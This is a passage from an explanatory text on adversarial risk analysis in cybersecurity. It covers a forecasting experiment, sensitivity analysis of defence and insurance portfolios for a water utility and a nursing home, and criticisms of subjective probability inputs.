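*Augmented Probability Simulation for solving Sequential Games* (Naveiro, Ekin and colleagues, 2022) suggests the combination in the fourth row, using Monte Carlo to explore the options broadly and augmented simulation to refine the answer.

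Most firms choosing security controls are probably in the first two rows, because their budgets rule out many portfolios and an outsider can see only some of the controls. Before adopting a more complicated algorithm, the analyst should remove portfolios the firm cannot afford, group the rest by what the Attacker sees, and calculate prices and rare events exactly. She can also first test any new program on the one-asset problem, where the expected loss should be 110 without the defence and 100 with it.

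## Testing the forecast and the recommendation

A program that solves the one-asset problem correctly can still give bad advice if its inputs are bad. The Defender needs to check both whether her attack forecast is accurate and whether her chosen defence would still be a good choice if it weren't. In the one-asset problem, a defence costing 100 was worth buying if the forecast probability of attack was above 62.5%. If she forecasts 70% and the true probability is 95%, she is still right to buy the defence. If she forecasts 60% and the true probability is 65%, she wrongly declines it, even though her forecast is much more accurate.

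### An experiment on forecasting other people's decisions

Gomez and colleagues tested whether people forecast better when they think about the other person's decision first. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in a laboratory in Spain to forecast whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May, then the UK's prime minister, would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis-based drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court tournament. Part of the participants' pay depended on how accurate their forecasts were.

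For each decision, participants answered four questions on a scale from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10:

1. How likely is this person to act?
2. What is the lowest chance of success at which they would act?
3. What chance of success do they have?
4. How likely is this person to act? (The first question again.)

Gomez and colleagues then rebuilt each forecast from the second and third answers, using the four rules compared earlier: a strict maximiser, the normal formula, the logit rule and the ratio rule.

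The first test was whether people's direct forecasts agreed with their other answers. A direct forecast counts as consistent if it is above 50% when the chance of success is above the threshold for acting, and below 50% otherwise. Of the first answers, 70.2% were consistent, compared with about 51% expected if the answers had been unrelated, so people's direct forecasts partly reflect this kind of reasoning. On all three events, 36.5% of participants were consistent, which is close to the 35% expected if every answer had a 70% chance of being consistent. The inconsistencies therefore don't seem to come from a few careless people.

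After 30 days, Gomez and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They report the comparison as intervals for the average difference from the direct forecast:

| Rule for rebuilding the forecast | Accuracy compared with direct forecasts |
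|---|---|
| Strict maximiser (always 0, ½ or 1) | Worse |
| Normal formula | Better |
| Logit rule | Better |
| Ratio rule | Better |

The three successful rules were about equally accurate, though the logit rule was perhaps slightly more accurate than the ratio rule. None was very accurate. With every rule, about half of the individual forecasts scored worse than 0.25.

### Where the improvement came from

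None of the three events happened. May did not call a general election before she left office, Coca-Cola did not announce such a drink, and Nadal spent the period playing on clay. Each forecast's Brier score is therefore the square of the probability it gave, and any forecast above 50% favoured the wrong outcome.

According to the consistency figures, about 41% of the direct forecasts were above 50%. A rebuilt forecast is above 50% whenever the chance of success is above the threshold, which was true in about 47% of cases. The rebuilt forecasts therefore pointed the wrong way slightly more often than the direct ones, so the three successful rules must have scored better because their forecasts were less extreme.

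For example, suppose two people give forecasts of 90% and 10% for an event that does not happen. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.01, an average of 0.41. If a rule moves both forecasts halfway towards 50%, they become 70% and 30%, and the average score falls to 0.29, although neither person has learned anything about the event. The logit rule can score no worse than 0.53, because its forecasts never exceed 73%. The strict maximiser instead pushes every judgement to near certainty, and would average about 0.47 here.

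A fairer comparison would move the direct forecasts towards 50% by the same amount and test whether the rebuilt forecasts still score better. Gomez and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could run this comparison. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence that untrained forecasters are too confident, but weak evidence that modelling the other person's decision improves accuracy.

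Two further results are a little more encouraging. About three in ten answers changed when people answered the first question again, and the changed forecasts scored 0.05 better on average. Averaged over all participants, the gain was about 0.015. Gomez and colleagues also averaged the rebuilt forecasts of people who had been consistent on all three events, and the average scored 0.194, the same as a constant forecast of 44% would have scored.

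The experiment also differs from the Defender's problem. None of the events was a cyberattack, and the participants were members of the public, not security analysts. There were 288 forecasts but only three outcomes. The three decision-makers were public figures whose aims were widely known, and nobody was trying to deter them. A Defender needs to know how an attack forecast changes with her defence, and the experiment did not test this.

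The third question, as shown on screen, also asked participants for May's actual chance of winning, but the method needs the chance she thought she had. The two may be close for a politician who reads opinion polls, but they can differ widely for an Attacker who can't see a firm's backups.

Breaking a judgement into parts seems to help only with some quantities. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two published studies in which people estimated a quantity by multiplying several others. This improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not for six other problems. If the same holds for attack forecasts, the method should help most when the Defender doesn't know whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in a thousand, and least when she already thinks it is about even.

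### Testing forecasts against real attacks

Rios Insua and colleagues, Rajala, Joshi and colleagues, and Wang and Neil do not compare a forecast with later attacks. Raj and colleagues come closest, but their check against real campaigns reuses some of their own inputs. Gomez and colleagues say their approach still needs to be developed and validated for cybersecurity. These studies therefore give no evidence that ARA predicts cyberattacks better than a count of past attacks or an expert's guess.

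A single firm could not run a useful test of its forecast. Suppose it forecasts a 4% chance of an attack each year with traffic filtering, and the true chance is 8%. Among 100 similar firms, the forecast implies about four attacks a year, with a standard deviation of about two. The true chance implies about eight, which is two standard deviations above the forecast and reasonable grounds to doubt it. One firm would need about a century to collect the same evidence, but an insurer with several hundred similar customers could do it in a year.

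The insurer would need to record a forecast for each level of defence before the year began. It should then compare the number of attacks with the number forecast, because the Brier score barely separates good forecasts from poor ones when events are rare. If 4% of firms suffer an attack, a correct forecast of 4% for each firm scores 0.0384, and a forecast of zero scores 0.04. The insurer would also have to allow for differences between customers. Firms often buy filtering because they expect attacks, so firms with filtering may suffer more attacks than firms without it, even if filtering deters attackers.

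### Checking whether a recommendation is robust

Without such tests, the Defender can still use sensitivity analysis to find out how wrong her inputs would have to be before she should choose differently. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend it especially when the best options have similar scores and many inputs are matters of judgement. It applies to inputs about the Defender's own controls as well as those about the Attacker. Zhang and Malacaria (2025) point out in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* that precise security measurements are notoriously hard to get, and that errors in them can significantly change a model's results.

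A reasonable procedure is:

1. Vary one input at a time and note the value at which the best defence changes.
2. Vary several inputs together, because their effects may depend on each other.
3. Give the Attacker a different goal.
4. Change what he can see.
5. Discard the defences that do worse than some other defence throughout, and compare those that remain.

Rajala's model of a water utility adapts the document company's case to a state-sponsored Attacker who can flood the utility's control systems with traffic up to 30 times a year. The filtering plans and their prices are the same, but the utility can also buy a €200 policy that covers 80% of the damage or a €600 policy that covers 90%. A successful flood lasts about 25 minutes and, at €40,000 an hour, costs the utility about €16,600.

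The published scores match a hand calculation if the most the utility can lose is €1.5 million:

| Portfolio | Published score | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gbps of filtering, no insurance | 0.9874 | €12,000 |
| 1,000 gbps of filtering, €200 policy | 0.9872 | €12,200 |
| No filtering, €600 policy | 0.9501 | €48,000 |
| No filtering, no insurance | 0.5669 | €480,000 |

The last figure corresponds to about 29 successful floods.

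Rajala's own sensitivity test for this case, with a budget of €4,800, varies only the Defender's attitude to risk, so it doesn't test any input that describes the Attacker. The best choice is no filtering and the €600 policy for all six values he tries. This result was almost inevitable, because the policy removes 90% of a very large loss for €600, while the Defender expects nearly every flood to get through any filtering she can afford.

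The budget matters more, because the policy alone costs the utility about €48,000 a year, including uncovered damage, compared with €12,000 for the largest filtering plan. Adding €7,200 to the €4,800 budget would therefore save about €36,000 a year.

### Varying the Attacker's inputs

The size of the floods is a good input to vary first, because the evidence about it conflicts. Rajala's Defender expects floods of about 40 gbps on average, while the averages in the two industry reports he cites are 2.69 and 23 gbps. Suppose there are still 29 floods a year and the distribution keeps the same shape. If the average is below about 7 gbps, a utility with a €4,800 budget should buy 10 gbps of filtering instead of the policy. If it is below about 5 gbps, even a utility with no budget limit should prefer that plan to the €12,000 one. One reported average is below both thresholds and the other is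 above both, so the utility should find out what kind of flood it is likely to face before it spends anything.

These thresholds depend on the number of floods, which an analyst would miss by varying only their size. With 29 floods a year, 10 gbps of filtering is better than the €600 policy if fewer than 9% of floods would get through it. With five floods a year, the threshold is 5%. With two, the policy is better even if the filtering stops every flood.

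The recommendation also depends on the chance of a flood above 1,000 gbps being almost zero. Rajala's best portfolio has no insurance because no flood in the model is that large, although he notes that some real ones are. At his prices, adding the €200 policy is worthwhile if the utility expects at least 0.015 successful floods a year, or about one every 65 years.

The Attacker's assumed goal is also doubtful. Rajala describes him as wanting to damage infrastructure and public trust, but the Attacker's utility function subtracts the cost of renting a botnet and the risk of a €1.5 million fine. A state-sponsored group might not care about either. If it launches 30 floods regardless, the 1,000 gbps plan still works unless a flood is large enough to overwhelm it, but the 10 gbps plan becomes useless. The Defender expects the 10 gbps plan to stop fewer than one flood in a thousand. Without insurance,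 it still scores higher than no filtering, but only because the Attacker, who expects smaller floods than she does, launches fewer when he sees it, so it would be equally useless if he could not see it.

### Keeping the defences that might be best

The Defender can put these doubts together by calculating the cost of each portfolio under several versions of the problem. The table uses Rajala's prices, but the last three versions are invented:

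| Version of the problem | Filtering only (1,000 gbps) | Filtering and €600 policy | €600 policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajala's model | €12,000 | €12,600 | €48,600 | €480,000 |
| One flood in ten gets through the filtering | €60,000 | €17,400 | €48,600 | €480,000 |
| If filtering stops him, he breaks in and does the same damage | €492,000 | €60,600 | €48,600 | €480,000 |
| There is only one flood a year | €12,000 | €12,600 | €2,300 | €16,600 |

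In every row, having neither filtering nor insurance costs more than having insurance alone, so the Defender can discard that option. Each of the other portfolios is the best in at least one row. The Defender can choose among them by comparing their regret, which is how much more each portfolio costs than the best one in the same row. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* uses a similar measure to judge whether a recommendation is robust to changes in the Attacker's utilities and beliefs.

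The largest regret is about €443,000 for filtering alone, €37,000 for the policy alone, and €12,000 for both. The Defender should probably buy both, although this is never the cheapest portfolio in Rajala's own model.

This assumes the policy covers break-ins. If it covers only floods, buying both costs €492,600 in the third row, because the filtering pushes the Attacker towards an uninsured kind of attack. Reading the policy would therefore be more useful than refining the distribution of flood sizes. Rajala similarly describes the purpose of sensitivity analysis as showing the decision-maker which judgements deserve more careful thought.

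The Defender can sometimes discard options without settling on exact utilities or probabilities. *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information* (Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo, 2020) develops methods for this and applies them to a military supply company that an opponent is watching with drones. One method is stochastic dominance. A defence dominates another if, for every amount of money, it makes a loss greater than that amount no more likely, and for some amounts less likely. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then prefer it to the other, whatever their attitude to risk. But the result depends on the options and outcomes in the model. In Rajala's model, 1,000 gbps of filtering without insurance dominates the same filtering with insurance, but only because no flood can get through.

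### Signs that something has gone wrong

Some mistakes leave signs that the Defender can look for before she acts on the results:

| Mistake | Sign | Likely effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions are too narrow | Many forecasts are 0 or 1, and known facts often fall outside the expert's ranges | Some defences seem to deter every Attacker |
| An attack option is missing | Simulated Attackers give up after one control, while real ones at similar firms switch methods | The benefit of that control is too high |
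| Related inputs are drawn separately | Some draws describe an Attacker who could not exist, such as a highly skilled gang with no money | Attacks that beat several controls seem too rare |
| Differences are smaller than the simulation error | The best option changes when the program runs again with new random numbers | The ranking of the top options is arbitrary |
| A formula or unit is wrong | A hand calculation on average values does not match the program | It could be anything, as in the document company's case |

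To check whether her expert's distributions are too narrow, the Defender can ask the expert for 90% ranges on 20 quantities that she can look up, such as ransoms paid in published cases. About 18 of the true values should fall inside the ranges. If only 12 do, the expert's ranges for the Attacker are probably too narrow as well. In the one-asset problem, widening the range of the Attacker's gain from 0–400 to 0–600 raises the forecast probability of an attack on the defended asset from 0 to about 17%.

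Rajala acknowledges the missing attack option as a limitation. In his water-utility model, the Attacker chooses only the number of floods, not their strength or length. Rajala also notes that attackers often use floods to distract from another attack. Filtering would make little difference to that other attack.

Rajala's nursing-home model shows what can happen when related inputs are drawn separately. An attack on the recommended portfolio reaches the ransom stage 1.6% of the time if its chances of getting past the three controls are independent. But a gang that can get past one control is probably better at getting past the others. Suppose one attack in ten comes from a skilled gang with these chances:

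| Control | Skilled gang gets past | Other attackers get past | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Endpoint detection | 98% | 78% | 80% |
| Backups | 65% | 15% | 20% |

The averages are the same as before, but about 4% of attacks now reach the ransom stage. With one attack a year, the more expensive insurance policy would save the home about €4,200 in ransom payments instead of €1,700. It costs €3,000 more than the cheaper one, so it becomes worth buying.

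The same problem affects an expert's errors. MacGregor's later chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying estimates is especially risky when their errors are correlated. Someone who overrates hackers in general may overestimate the chance of an attack, its chance of success and the damage it does. If each estimate is 1.5 times too high, their product, the expected loss, is about 3.4 times too high.

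Rajala's other sensitivity test varied the chance of getting past multi-factor authentication. The best portfolio sometimes changed and then changed back as he raised this chance in steps of one percentage point. He attributes this to random noise in the simulation, since the leading portfolios had nearly identical scores. The Defender should treat such portfolios as tied.

### The objection that the inputs are invented

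The most common objection to these forecasts and recommendations is that nobody has measured their inputs. Rajala cites Flage, Aven and Berner, who argue that subjective probabilities often rest on unjustified assumptions and incomplete information, and Wang, Di Maio and Zio, who similarly warn that these beliefs affect whether the recommended defences are valid. Even a score as precise as 0.9969 is calculated from dozens of judgements about people the analyst has never met.

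In *Modeling Cyber Adversaries*, a seminar at Purdue University in April, Jha (2026) defended the use of probabilities against the criticisms that attackers and defenders have different information, that inputs are correlated, that attackers adapt, and that there are no objective base rates. Jha called these "errors of naive practice" rather than faults in the method. In this view, other approaches approximate an ideal Bayesian analysis, and each relaxes some of its assumptions to make the problem easier.

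Jha seems right about the first three. An ARA model can give the Attacker and the Defender different information, sample related inputs jointly, and let the Attacker respond to each defence. A model that leaves these out is poor, but the analyst can improve it by adding them.

Better practice can't supply missing base rates. An analyst can use wider distributions but must still decide how wide, and that choice can change the advice. In the one-asset problem, widening the range of the Attacker's gain from 100–300 to 0–400 cut the most the Defender should pay from 140 to 110. Data from similar firms would help, but no such data exist for many targeted attacks.

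Blaming practice also makes the method hard to criticise, because any failure can count as the analyst's mistake. Specialists made many of the mistakes in published cases, including a missing conversion to euros, a variance used as a standard deviation, and a risk-seeking utility function described as risk-averse. A small firm's analyst would probably make more. A firm deciding whether to use the method should consider how well it works when ordinary analysts apply it, which nobody has measured.

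However, a Defender who refuses to write down a probability still makes a judgement about it. If she pays 100 for the defence in the one-asset problem, she is acting as if an attack on the undefended asset were more than 62.5% likely. Writing the number down lets a colleague disagree with it. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the precise scores than to the use of judgement.

Rajala suggests checking the results against the Gordon–Loeb model, an economic model of security spending. Under the model's assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. The water utility's filtering costs 2.5% of its expected loss, which is within that limit. This is a weak check, because a plan costing €170,000 would also be within the limit and the expected loss comes from the same judgements as the rest of the analysis.

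It is more useful to ask how accurate each input has to be. With Rajala's figures, multi-factor authentication costs the nursing home €1,500 a year and saves it about €29,300 if there is one attack a year. It is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above about 5% a year, and an expert may be able to judge with some confidence whether it is. The choice between the two insurance policies depends on how often attackers get past all three controls, which is much harder to estimate. The home can reasonably buy the authentication now, then get quotes and better information before choosing a policy.
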